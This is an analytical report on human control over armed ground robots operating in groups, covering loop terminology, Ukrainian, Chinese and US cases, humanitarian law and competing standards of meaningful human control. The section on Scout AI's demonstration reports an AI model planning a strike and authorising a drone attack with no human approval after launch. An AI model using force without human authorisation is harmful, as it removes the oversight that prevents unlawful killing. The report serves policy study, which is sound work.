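# Meaningful human control over armed ground robots that operate in networked groups

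## Armed ground robots in groups and the three modes of human control

An armed ground robot, which military texts call an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is an uncrewed vehicle or legged machine that moves on land and carries a weapon. Soldiers remotely drive many of the machines now in use, but armies and their engineers are also working on groups of two or more robots that exchange data and adjust their actions to one another. A person may approve each use of force by such a group, supervise the group, or only set its limits beforehand. States, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much control a person must have. Many of them call the standard "meaningful human control" but disagree about what it requires.

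Suppose four robots are searching a street in a town where two armies are fighting. The first robot stops at a corner and its heat camera picks up a figure in a doorway, but a parked van blocks its shot. The third robot, forty metres further on, has a clear line of fire to the doorway, although its camera shows only a dark opening. Software sends the figure's position from the first robot to the third, which turns its gun. A soldier two kilometres away is looking at a screen that now shows a box around a grey shape and a button next to it.

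The soldier may be about to make a decision, or simply to approve a result that the software reached several steps earlier. To tell which, we have to break the robots' work into separate steps.

### The work of a robot, function by function

A ground robot moves by steering, finding a route and avoiding obstacles, and it senses by collecting images, heat, sound or laser distances. Detecting means picking out something in that data that deserves attention. Identifying means determining what it is, which gets harder as the categories get finer: a person, an armed person, an enemy soldier, an enemy soldier who is surrendering. Selecting a target means choosing a particular person or object to attack. Firing means using force, including its exact timing.

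*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the American think tank CNAS, divides the later stages more finely, listing tracking, cueing, prioritising, aiming and detonation as separate tasks. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides its chapters by broader purpose: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and the machine's monitoring of its own condition. Robot groups belong under interoperability, the ability of machines to work with one another.

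"Partly automated" means that machines perform some of these functions and people perform the rest. A Ukrainian National Guard regiment reported a mission in which a ground robot drove nearly 20 kilometres along a preset route without an operator stepping in, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The soldiers had scanned the route beforehand with a laser to build a three-dimensional model of it. They had automated the robot's movement. In the reverse case, a soldier steers the robot by hand for every metre while software marks people on the video and recommends which of them to shoot. This robot looks far less like a machine acting alone, but its software has a much larger part in the use of force.

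People use the word "autonomous" for at least three different things. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the relation between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs, and they argue that the three vary independently. For example, a land mine and a toaster are both simple mechanical devices that work unsupervised once set, but they perform very different tasks. Sophisticated software doesn't by itself imply less human control either, since a person may still decide every shot that a very sophisticated robot fires.

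### In, on and out of the loop

The relation between person and machine is usually described in terms of a loop. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009, a long-range plan for uncrewed aircraft, contains an early official use of "on the loop". The loop is the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected computers to complete this cycle in a tiny fraction of a second, so that people would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used three categories similar to the ones that follow.

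With a human in the loop, the robots cannot use force until a person approves. The standard example is the SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. Its heat and motion sensors detect a person and send a warning to a command centre, where soldiers can talk to the intruder and decide whether to fire. The SGR-1 is stationary, so it is related to the ground robots covered here but not quite one of them. The clearest example is an explosive-carrying vehicle whose operator steers it to the target by remote control and detonates it.

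With a human on the loop, the robots can use force on their own while a person watches and can stop them. The nearest example on land is an armoured vehicle with an active protection system, such as the Russian Arena, which automatically engages incoming rockets because the crew would react too late. An uncrewed vehicle with the same equipment and a supervisor at a screen would be a ground robot with a human on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems with this kind of supervision. The systems protected bases and vehicles with people in them, and they fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft, with the South Korean sentry as a possible exception.

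With a human out of the loop, the robots select and attack targets after activation, and either no one can intervene or no one is required to. A robot with a stop button is still out of the loop if no one is assigned to watch it. The land mine is an old example, and in the air Scharre and Horowitz point to the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern until it finds an enemy radar and then dives into it. There seems to be no well-documented case of a mobile ground robot that fights this way. A hypothetical example is a vehicle that drives out of radio range with instructions to fire at anything shaped like a tank inside a given square kilometre.

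Official terms don't match these modes exactly. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that "autonomous weapon system" in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons on the loop as well as out of it. Human Rights Watch itself uses "fully autonomous" for weapons out of the loop and for those whose human supervision is too limited to count. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials often cite a nonexistent American rule requiring a human in the loop.

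A revision of US targeting doctrine in April 2026 shows how ambiguous the phrases are in practice. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the revised text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements could both be true if they refer to different functions.

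### One machine in several modes

Scharre and Horowitz say that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless the task is named. Likewise, a control mode describes the relation between human and machine for one function at one moment. One possible arrangement in the street is as follows.

| Function | What happens in the street | Control mode |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Each robot steers itself, and the soldier can halt any of them | On the loop |
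| Sensing | Cameras and microphones run continuously, and nobody checks each reading | Out of the loop |
| Detecting | Software marks the figure and passes over whatever it does not recognise | Out of the loop |
| Identifying | Software proposes "armed person", and the soldier must confirm or reject this | In the loop |
| Selecting a target | The soldier must accept this figure as a target | In the loop |
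| Assigning the shooter | Software picks the third robot, and the soldier can overrule the choice | On the loop |
| Firing | The gun cannot fire until the soldier presses the button | In the loop |

The term "human in the loop" accurately describes this group at the trigger, where a soldier decides whether to fire. But that decision depends on detection, which the software does without human involvement. If the software fails to detect a child behind the figure, the soldier sees no box marking the child. The sixth row, assigning a shooter, applies only to groups, because with a single robot there is no choice of which robot fires.

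The mode of control can also change from one minute to the next. Human Rights Watch described the SGR-1 sentry as unable to fire without a human command, but also cited an engineering journal's report that it has an automatic mode. Scharre and Horowitz found that sources conflict on this point. If the automatic mode exists, someone could switch the gun from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it. The Air Force planners wanted this flexibility for aircraft. Commanders would set the level of autonomy by type of mission and sometimes by phase, and people monitoring the mission would be able to change it instantly.

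The mode of control can also change without anyone switching it. Link loss, an interruption of communication between the operator and the robots or among the robots, can leave supervised robots unsupervised if their design lets them keep firing. Speed has a similar effect. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotics writer Peter Singer as saying that the operator of an American gun system used against mortar shells has half a second to overrule it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors of such systems may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, but note that they can still shut the system down. On that account, the supervisor is effectively out of the loop until the first shot has been fired, and on the loop after that.

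### Separate robots, coordinated teams and swarms

Robots operating in the same place are not necessarily a group, because people may be doing all the coordination. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* recounts an attack in Ukraine's Kharkiv region in summer 2025, in which several remotely controlled vehicles carrying explosives approached a Russian position. One rushed in and detonated while the others held back and observed. If each vehicle responded only to its own operator, the operators were coordinating the attack, even though it would have looked from above as if the machines were. People can also divide tasks among robots entirely by themselves, so a division of labour doesn't make the robots a group either. Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) describes such a division near Lyptsi in December 2024, where Ukrainian ground vehicles took on surveillance, mine clearing and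 machine-gun fire.

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, defines a swarm by communication and coordination among its machines, and suggests the term "proto-swarms" for attacks by many machines that don't coordinate. She divides swarms into centralised and decentralised kinds. In a centralised swarm, a leader directs every unit or passes tasks down through layers. A decentralised swarm has no leader. Its units vote or bid for tasks, or each responds to its neighbours and a collective pattern emerges. Many roboticists use "swarm" only for the decentralised kind. This report follows them, using "coordinated team" for a group in which a central planner, human or machine, assigns tasks, and "decentralised swarm" for a group without one.

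It is easier to plan what a centralised team will do, but the team depends on its leader and is slow to distribute commands. A swarm has no single point of failure and needs less radio capacity, which is why armies find it attractive. However, its overall behaviour is harder to predict because each unit acts on local information. Verbruggen observes that only the individual machines physically exist, so an operator cannot command the swarm as such. Instead, the operator changes a setting or steers one unit, and the collective behaviour shifts.

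Sharing data gives the robots a common map. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes three to five small robots that guard a building after the infantry has moved on. Each robot has to know the layout, its own position and the positions of the others. Satellite positioning, motion sensors and landmark recognition all have problems indoors, and in 2016 it was difficult to merge maps from robots whose positions were uncertain. A soldier's knowledge is also hard to add, because the robots can't use an instruction to watch "a shed in the back" until their map contains something that the software can match to a shed.

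With a common map, one robot can pass a target to another, along with any errors. If the first robot in the street misjudges its heading by two degrees, a person 100 metres away appears about three and a half metres off on the shared map, which may be in the next doorway. The third robot may also receive only a position and the label "armed person", without the image someone would need to check the label. The designers therefore have to fix a group decision rule, which sets how the readings of several robots become one action. It covers how one robot's detection becomes another robot's aim, and whether a second sensor must agree first.

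Shared data also lets the robots move together, one advancing while another covers it. An order to one robot then affects the others. For example, if a soldier halts the advancing robot, the one covering it may move up to fill the gap.

### What is particular to the ground

Much of the writing on armed autonomy is about aircraft and missile defence, but there is less margin for error on the ground. Human Rights Watch reports that the SGR-1 can detect a person two miles away by day, but it watches a border zone. In a town, a person may come round a corner thirty metres from the robot, which leaves very little time for anyone to look, think and refuse an attack.

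Operators often see least when a group most needs human judgement, inside buildings and at corners. Walls block cameras and radio, and Young and Kott warn that robots on different floors of a building may be unable to see each other or keep reliable radio contact. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) points out that the operator looks through a low-mounted camera and needs a drone overhead to see the overall situation.

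Residents, medics and soldiers who want to surrender may all be within a few steps of a legitimate target. Human Rights Watch doubts that a robot could tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, since the difference lies in what the person intends. In the Kharkiv attack, a sheet of cardboard reading "We want to surrender" appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers then climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. A system designed to detect human shapes and weapons could miss such a sign.

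### The basic legal rules

The laws of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, apply to robots too. The Turkish channel A News made the same point about autonomous weapons in its report on the UN weapons talks of November 2026. Under this law, an attack is any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so a sentry that returns fire is also attacking. Three rules govern every attack.

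- Distinction: the parties must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants, at military objectives, and at civilians while these take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian death, injury or damage out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
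- Precautions: those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep harm to civilians low, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

A related rule forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, which protected the two soldiers from the moment they raised the cardboard.

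## How armed robot groups are controlled today

Most of what the public knows about armed ground robots in combat comes from Ukraine, where people normally control them remotely. The two Russian soldiers who surrendered in the Kharkiv region, for example, did so to robots that people were driving from a distance. China and the United States have shown robots that do more by themselves, but only in drills and trials. To judge any of these cases, we need to know who or what moves the robots, finds the target and approves the shot, and where that information comes from.

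### Ukraine: the surrender of summer 2025

Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced the operation on Facebook in July 2025. Its statement, reported in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025), said two earlier attacks on the position by neighbouring units had failed. The brigade gave more detail in an April 2026 press release, which appears in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. According to the release, the brigade sent four remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. The first blew up the entrance to the position, and the Russians took cover inside. The second stopped at the bunker entrance, and the remaining soldiers then wrote their message on the cardboard. Aerial drones escorted them to the Ukrainian lines.

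Infantry had already attacked this position, so people had chosen the target before the robots set off. People also drove the vehicles, so an operator presumably stopped the second one at the entrance and chose not to detonate its charge. The operators could see the scene through cameras, so they could hold back once the men inside surrendered, as the law requires.

Almost all the evidence, including the video, comes from the brigade. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko write in the CNN report *'Robots don't bleed'* that the claim that this was the first capture of its kind is hard to corroborate. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the operation, told them that the position fell "without a single shot being fired". That is true only in a narrow sense, because an aerial drone had dropped a bomb to clear the way and one of the robots had blown itself up.

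The brigade also called it the first confirmed successful assault by unmanned machines alone, but the Khartiia Brigade had already claimed that the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 took place without infantry. Khartiia's spokesman said on television that the attack involved "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment", but did not give its date, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The new element in 2025 was probably the taking of prisoners.

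The number of operators is uncertain. Kottasová and colleagues write that "a pilot" controlled the land robots and drones from miles away, which may not be a literal count. The brigade credited a whole platoon. Neither account mentions robots exchanging data, so on this evidence the four vehicles were not a robot group.

### The claim of over 100 operations

Zinkevych's unit, NC13, specialises in armed ground robots. In April 2026 an unnamed member of the unit told the news agency AFP that it had carried out more than 100 operations with them, including attacks on soldiers, shelters and command posts. For a full robotic assault, the unit sends five or six explosive vehicles at once, along with other robots that carry weapons. According to TAG24, the same person said Russian soldiers had repeatedly mistaken these attacks for an infantry advance and abandoned their positions.

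No independent count supports the figure of 100. The best evidence on control comes from Zinkevych, who told Kottasová and colleagues that he could see some processes being automated, but that "the final decision must always be made by a human" because he doubted that software could tell friend from foe. This is a commander's opinion about what should happen and doesn't establish what happened in each of the 100 operations, though it is consistent with the remote control that the brigade describes.

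Other Ukrainian units have reported smaller assaults. In May 2026 the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots. One distracted the defenders while another took 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a Ukrainian news report in Russian. In July the 33rd Assault Regiment published footage of robots firing heavy machine guns. The commander of its drone battalion, who goes by "Artem", said that aerial drones had scouted the area and directed the fire, and that one of the drones hit a Russian soldier who was running for cover in a building. He said all the ground robots returned to base.

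In the account that Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* relays, Artem doesn't explain how the ground robots received their targets. The drone pilots may have passed them on by voice, in which case people coordinated the attack, or the machines may have exchanged positions directly. Antena 3 also reports that the Russian defence ministry described two Ukrainian machine-gun robots near Orikhiv, in the Zaporizhzhia region. We therefore have a Russian source as well as the Ukrainian army for the use of such robots in combat, but we rely on the Ukrainian army's word for how it controls them.

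### The assault by 28 robots

The largest reported attack by armed ground robots took place at the end of October 2026, and news of it came from the Russian side. The pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka circulated footage on 1 November, and the Russian channel Voyenny Osvedomitel listed the robots' weapons on 5 November. According to Defence24's account of that list, 18 vehicles carried two Swedish AT4 grenade launchers each, two had American Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives. The channel said the robots belonged to the Ukrainian 3rd Army Corps, which includes the brigade that took the two prisoners.

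The attack seems to have failed because the Russians spotted the robots early, as they crossed the open ground between the armies by day. According to Axe, in *Роботи замість піхоти*, the Ukrainian version of an article for Euromaidan Press, Russian troops noticed them from far away and stopped them mainly with FPV drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The Russian channel claimed that other Russian drones dropped munitions on them. The footage is an edited series of drone strikes, and Axe could not tell from it whether any robot got close enough to attack. Remote control can also fail when radio and satellite links are jammed or fibre-optic cables snag on trees, as 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* notes, but none of these reports blames a lost link for the attack's failure.

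The reports disagree on whether the attack is confirmed. Axe calls it the largest confirmed attack by ground robots in the war. Defence24 treats both the number of robots and the outcome as unconfirmed, and found no public confirmation from the Ukrainian command by 6 November. The sources date the attack to either 28 October or about 30 October and name different Russian divisions as the defenders. 24 Канал attributes its story to Igal Levin, an Israeli commentator who had been analysing Russian posts. The figure of 28 seems to come from the same few Russian channels, so the articles do little to corroborate one another. Those channels had the footage, but also a reason to exaggerate the victory.

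Nobody seems to have published how many operators drove the 28 robots, or whether the robots shared any data. 24 Канал describes the robots as remotely controlled. If each had its own driver, the attack took 28 drivers as well as any drone pilots, and the robots did not operate as a group. A much smaller crew would have had to drive the robots in turns or leave part of the work to software.

The corps's account of its earlier Operation Vivaldi, in the same sector, suggests that each robot had its own driver. According to Defence24, operators fired the robots' grenade launchers at Russian positions and then detonated the robots inside the fortifications. However, the corps also uses heavy aerial drones to set ground robots down more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and 24 Канал says, without offering evidence, that these robots then advance autonomously to their assigned targets.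 "Autonomously" could mean only that the robots follow a stored route, as the National Guard's robot did, in which case a person may still control the weapon.

### Supply missions and combat missions

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 25,143 missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In most of them, the robots brought ammunition, food and water to the front or evacuated wounded soldiers. UNITED24 Media reports only "dozens" of assaults by robots with gun turrets.

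That is fewer than NC13 claims, but the unit may also be counting attacks by explosive vehicles, which have no turret. Even if all of its first 100 operations had taken place in August, they would have made up about 0.4 per cent of that month's missions.

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 9,072 missions in March 2026, including supply runs, according to UNITED24 Media. Deccan Herald reported more than 9,000 missions that month by ground vehicles carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons. Both cite the Defence Ministry and are almost certainly describing the same total, so Deccan Herald was probably wrong to describe all the missions as armed, which would exaggerate how often Ukraine uses robots in combat.

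Claims about how long the robots last in combat vary just as widely. Kottasová and colleagues report the 3rd Army Corps's claim that a single robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with a battery recharge every two days. The corps may have picked its best case. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them, and that soldiers have to follow them into a captured trench to hold it or at least to replace batteries.

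### China: the "robot wolves"

The best-known Chinese machines are four-legged robots that state media call "robot wolves". In a street-fighting drill in March 2026, different robots served as scouts, attackers and support. They shared a map, and soldiers directed them through one command terminal. Chinese state media say that the robots identify and aim at targets, and that a person gives the final confirmation before they fire.

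If this is accurate, the wolves come much closer to a robot group than anything reported from Ukraine. They share data through the map, and the soldiers command the whole pack from a single terminal. The software would also decide what counts as a target and point the gun, which people do in the Ukrainian attacks. A human would be in the loop for firing, but possibly for nothing before it.

State media are the only source for the claim, and "final confirmation" could mean different things. The soldier might confirm each shot after looking at the scout's picture of the target, or might confirm once for a whole building and let the attack robots fire on targets throughout it. In the second case, no human would approve most of the individual shots. Footage of a drill wouldn't show which arrangement was used, because a robot under remote control can look exactly like one that steers itself.

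Further versions of the wolves appeared around the Zhuhai air show in late 2026, and Chinese commentators have doubted how autonomous they are. If these doubts are right, soldiers must be making more of the decisions than the publicity suggests, which is partly good news for human control. But an army has reason to exaggerate both its robots' autonomy, to impress rivals, and its soldiers' control over them, to reassure everyone else.

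### The United States: the Fort Knox trial

The American trial that comes closest to a robot group took place on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, Kentucky, where DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four driverless vehicles to search for targets together. The fullest account is OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report based on Eric Pilgrim's 22 October article on the US Army's website.

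The trial began with a simulated warning from satellite images, which an operator used to assign the mission to the four vehicles. To set their route, the vehicles needed only a grid marked over passable ground. They then read the terrain with their own sensors. The lead vehicle drove up a track while the other three waited behind. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came forward as the leader reached the top of the hill.

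Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said the vehicles drove, detected and tracked by themselves. For each detection, the operator received a cropped image of what the robot had seen and decided what to do about it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes a DARPA blog post in which Gregory said the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger."

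Campbell and Slayton (2026) wrote in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that the robots could "coordinate attacks", which sounds like more than Gregory claimed. The two statements are compatible if the robots coordinate their positions and a person then releases the weapon. However, the published accounts don't make clear whether software or the operator sent the two covering vehicles forward. If software did, it was placing armed robots before anyone had approved an attack. If the operator did, the "pack" was closer to four self-driving vehicles under one commander.

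Three of the vehicles also carried a drone in a closed box. According to the Army's photo captions, these were single-use attack drones from Anduril, on vehicles from Overland AI. A technician at the trial said soldiers could mount machine guns or rockets as well. The person at the screen may therefore have to choose among several weapons on several vehicles, in addition to deciding whether to fire.

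Everything known about the trial comes from the Army and DARPA. About two dozen military and government visitors watched it, but OKDIARIO points out that the Army has published no figures for correct detections, mistakes or response times. The driving software has a longer track record. It comes from RACER, a programme on which DARPA spent about five years and which aimed to cross rough country at least as fast as a human driver. DARPA says that the software predicts what is likely to happen next instead of just reacting to what is in front of the vehicle, and that a final experiment at Fort Irwin, California, showed that it works. That experiment is evidence about driving and doesn't show that the robots can tell a soldier from a farmer. DARPA plans another test in December 2026 to get soldiers' opinions.

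### Other American tests

The Army has also been testing small ground robots that ride on a Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. Trevithick (2026), in *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones*, expects such swarms to give the Army new options for scouting and attacking. It isn't established whether the Bradley's crew, a separate operator or the software would control the robots once they leave the vehicle, so the case can't yet be assigned a control mode.

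In a trial at Fort Bragg called Project Sandhills 2.0, soldiers worked with autonomous trucks, obstacle-breaching robots and swarms of aerial drones. The equipment included a counter-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to engage, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026).

Military Times also describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers operated a simulated mixed formation for two weeks. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of drones, and it fought a human-controlled enemy force. The soldiers adapted quickly, and they rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex. Because the study was a simulation, it provides evidence about the soldiers but not about how real robots behave in mud and smoke.

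### Firing without approval

None of the cases so far documents a group of ground robots firing without a person's approval. The closest is a demonstration at a closed site in central California, where the start-up Scout AI used a ground vehicle and several aerial drones to destroy an unarmed truck (Jacobs, *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*).

A human started the mission by typing a command. A large AI model planned it and passed tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them flew to a truck and exploded. No human intervened after the start. The machines operated as a group because they exchanged instructions, and the human was out of the loop because software authorized the final strike.

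In Scout AI's demonstration, an aerial drone struck a truck, and the ground vehicle only carried the drone there. The truck was on a test site with no bystanders to confuse it with. The account comes from Scout AI, which sells the system and expected it to need at least another year of development before deployment. The company says the software follows defined rules of engagement and international law, but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned that it is hard to verify that models of this kind behave reliably. The demonstration still shows that the arrangement is technically possible on an easy target, and nothing in it would have prevented the company from mounting a gun on the ground vehicle.

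The table sets out who performs each function in the main cases. Where a source doesn't settle the point, the entry is "unclear".

| Case | Moving | Finding the target | Firing | Whose word we have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender in Kharkiv region, 2025 | In the loop: operators drive | In the loop: people chose the position beforehand | In the loop: operators detonate | The brigade and its video |
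| NC13's "over 100" operations | In the loop, as far as described | Unclear | In the loop, if practice follows the commander's view | An unnamed member of the unit |
| Assault by 28 robots, October 2026 | In the loop, by remote control | Unclear | Unclear whether any robot fired | Russian channels and their video |
| "Robot wolves", March 2026 | Unclear | Software identifies and aims | In the loop: a person confirms | Chinese state media |
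| Fort Knox, October 2026 | On the loop: vehicles drive, operators watch | Software detects, and the operator judges a cropped image | In the loop: the operator approves | The US Army and DARPA |
| Robots carried by a Bradley, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The US Army's tests |
| Scout AI demonstration | Out of the loop | Out of the loop | Out of the loop, by an aerial drone | The company |

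## What counts as meaningful human control

If the official accounts are right, the robots at Fort Knox and the Chinese robot wolves both had a human in the loop for the decision to fire. Whether this was meaningful human control depends on which of at least half a dozen standards we apply. The four robots in the street are a good test case because they aim by themselves and then wait for a soldier's approval to fire.

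### Control over each attack

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013. The British government had assured Parliament that people would always control its weapons. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 pressed the government to explain what kind of control it meant, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. States began using the phrase in 2014 in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

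The words "individual attacks" limit how much one decision can cover. A commander who authorised a week of fighting with one signature would be deciding almost nothing about any particular attack. In a memorandum to CCW delegates later in 2013, Article 36 set out three conditions for meaningful human control. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing the target and the likely effects of the weapon. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

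Merely pressing a button doesn't count as meaningful control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who fires whenever a computer gives the signal, with no real awareness of the situation, doesn't have control in any substantive sense.

By this standard, the soldier watching the street has taken the positive action but may well lack the information, because the screen may not show why the software labelled the grey shape "armed person" or what else is in the doorway. The group would come closer to meeting the standard if the soldier saw the first robot's full picture and approved each target separately. One approval for everybody in the building would probably fail, although lawyers could argue over whether clearing a building is one attack or several.

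Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. The campaign group Article 36 accepted that the term was open to interpretation and thought that states should negotiate its meaning. That is a reasonable position for campaigners, but it doesn't help a weapons reviewer who needs an answer now.

### Informed use of a tested weapon

Horowitz and Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), tried to make the phrase usable. They worried that a demanding definition would condemn weapons that armies have used for generations. A bomber crew in the Second World War, for example, often had little idea where each bomb would land. They therefore started from how people control existing weapons and named three components:

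- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

The street group could pass this test even with the same grey shape on the screen that concerned Article 36. If the soldier knows from realistic trials how often the software mistakes a broom for a rifle, and knows that the residents left yesterday, the soldier may have enough information to act lawfully without seeing the man's face. A gunner relies on a forward observer in the same way.

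The standard therefore depends heavily on testing, which outsiders can seldom check, as the lack of published figures from Fort Knox shows. It also uses existing practice as its benchmark, which is fair to soldiers but assumes that existing practice was good enough.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines control in a way that doesn't depend on a person pressing a button. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. The paper adapts these two conditions to machines.

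The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose the commander wants the robots to stop enemy soldiers from crossing the street but to spare anyone who surrenders. The man in the doorway now holds up a piece of cardboard to surrender. To track the commander's reasons, the group must change its behaviour at that moment. Software that recognises only bodies and rifles will leave the box where it is. The soldier watching the screen can still stop the attack, and that would satisfy the condition because the "system" includes people and procedures as well as machines. But the soldier has to be able to see the cardboard, and a cropped image like those at Fort Knox could cut it out.

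The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. A robot group makes this difficult because the understanding is split among several people. An engineer may know how the robots combine their sensor readings, while the commander knows the street and the soldier knows neither well. If no one person understands enough, the group fails the condition, even if a soldier approves every shot.

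On this account, having a human in the loop isn't sufficient for control and may not be necessary, since a robot that fired without approval could in principle satisfy both conditions. That conclusion makes the account unpopular with campaigners, but the account identifies faults that would be missed by checking only whether a human approved each shot. Control in this sense is hard to measure in practice because no trial can cover every reason a commander might have, and the commander's reasons may themselves be bad.

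### Control that varies with the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the level of human control a weapon needs depends on what it does, where it does it and against what, so no single level suits every weapon. In each case, the control must be enough to serve three purposes: catching the machine's mistakes, ensuring that a person can be held responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent, not a machine, makes life-and-death decisions.

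Amoroso and Tamburrini build on a five-level scale of human control by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first and strictest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software offers several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, nobody is involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the strictest levels to apply by default, with exceptions only where states have agreed on them. A system that shoots down incoming rockets could qualify for the veto level because its targets are objects and a human operator would react too slowly.

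The street group is on the third level because it selects one target and requests human approval. It would need an exception, which would be hard to justify because it fires at people in a town. An exception might be easier to justify if the same robots were guarding an empty minefield against vehicles. However, exceptions depend on an international agreement that states have not reached.

### Command instead of control

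Some military thinkers would drop the word "control". A captain gives the soldiers of a company a purpose and limits, relies on their training, and answers for the result, but doesn't control them as a driver controls a car. Kate Devitt, in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), applies this idea to autonomous weapons. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide while they are well how doctors should treat them later. Commanders would work out beforehand what the machines may do in situations too fast or too slow for a person to follow.

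This approach suits robot groups, especially decentralised swarms, better than the older standards do. For the street group, it shifts attention from the soldier's approval to the commander's order. The approval is an extra safeguard if the commander has carefully set the street, the hour and the kinds of target, but it can't replace those limits if the commander has only switched the robots on and left a private at the screen.

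The comparison between a group of robots and a company of soldiers has a serious flaw. Soldiers understand what an order is for, can refuse an unlawful one, and can go to prison. A captain can rely on their judgement in situations the order doesn't cover. A robot has nothing comparable, so the directive would have to anticipate much more than an order to soldiers does.

Britain took a related view at UN talks in September 2026. In an automatic transcript of the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), the British delegate based control over weapons on how states control their armed forces in general, and called human mechanisms only one part of a broader set of controls. In the British view, the judgement that the law requires has to stay human.

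### The American rule

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) takes from the Congressional Research Service. It also requires realistic testing and has a rule for lost communications.

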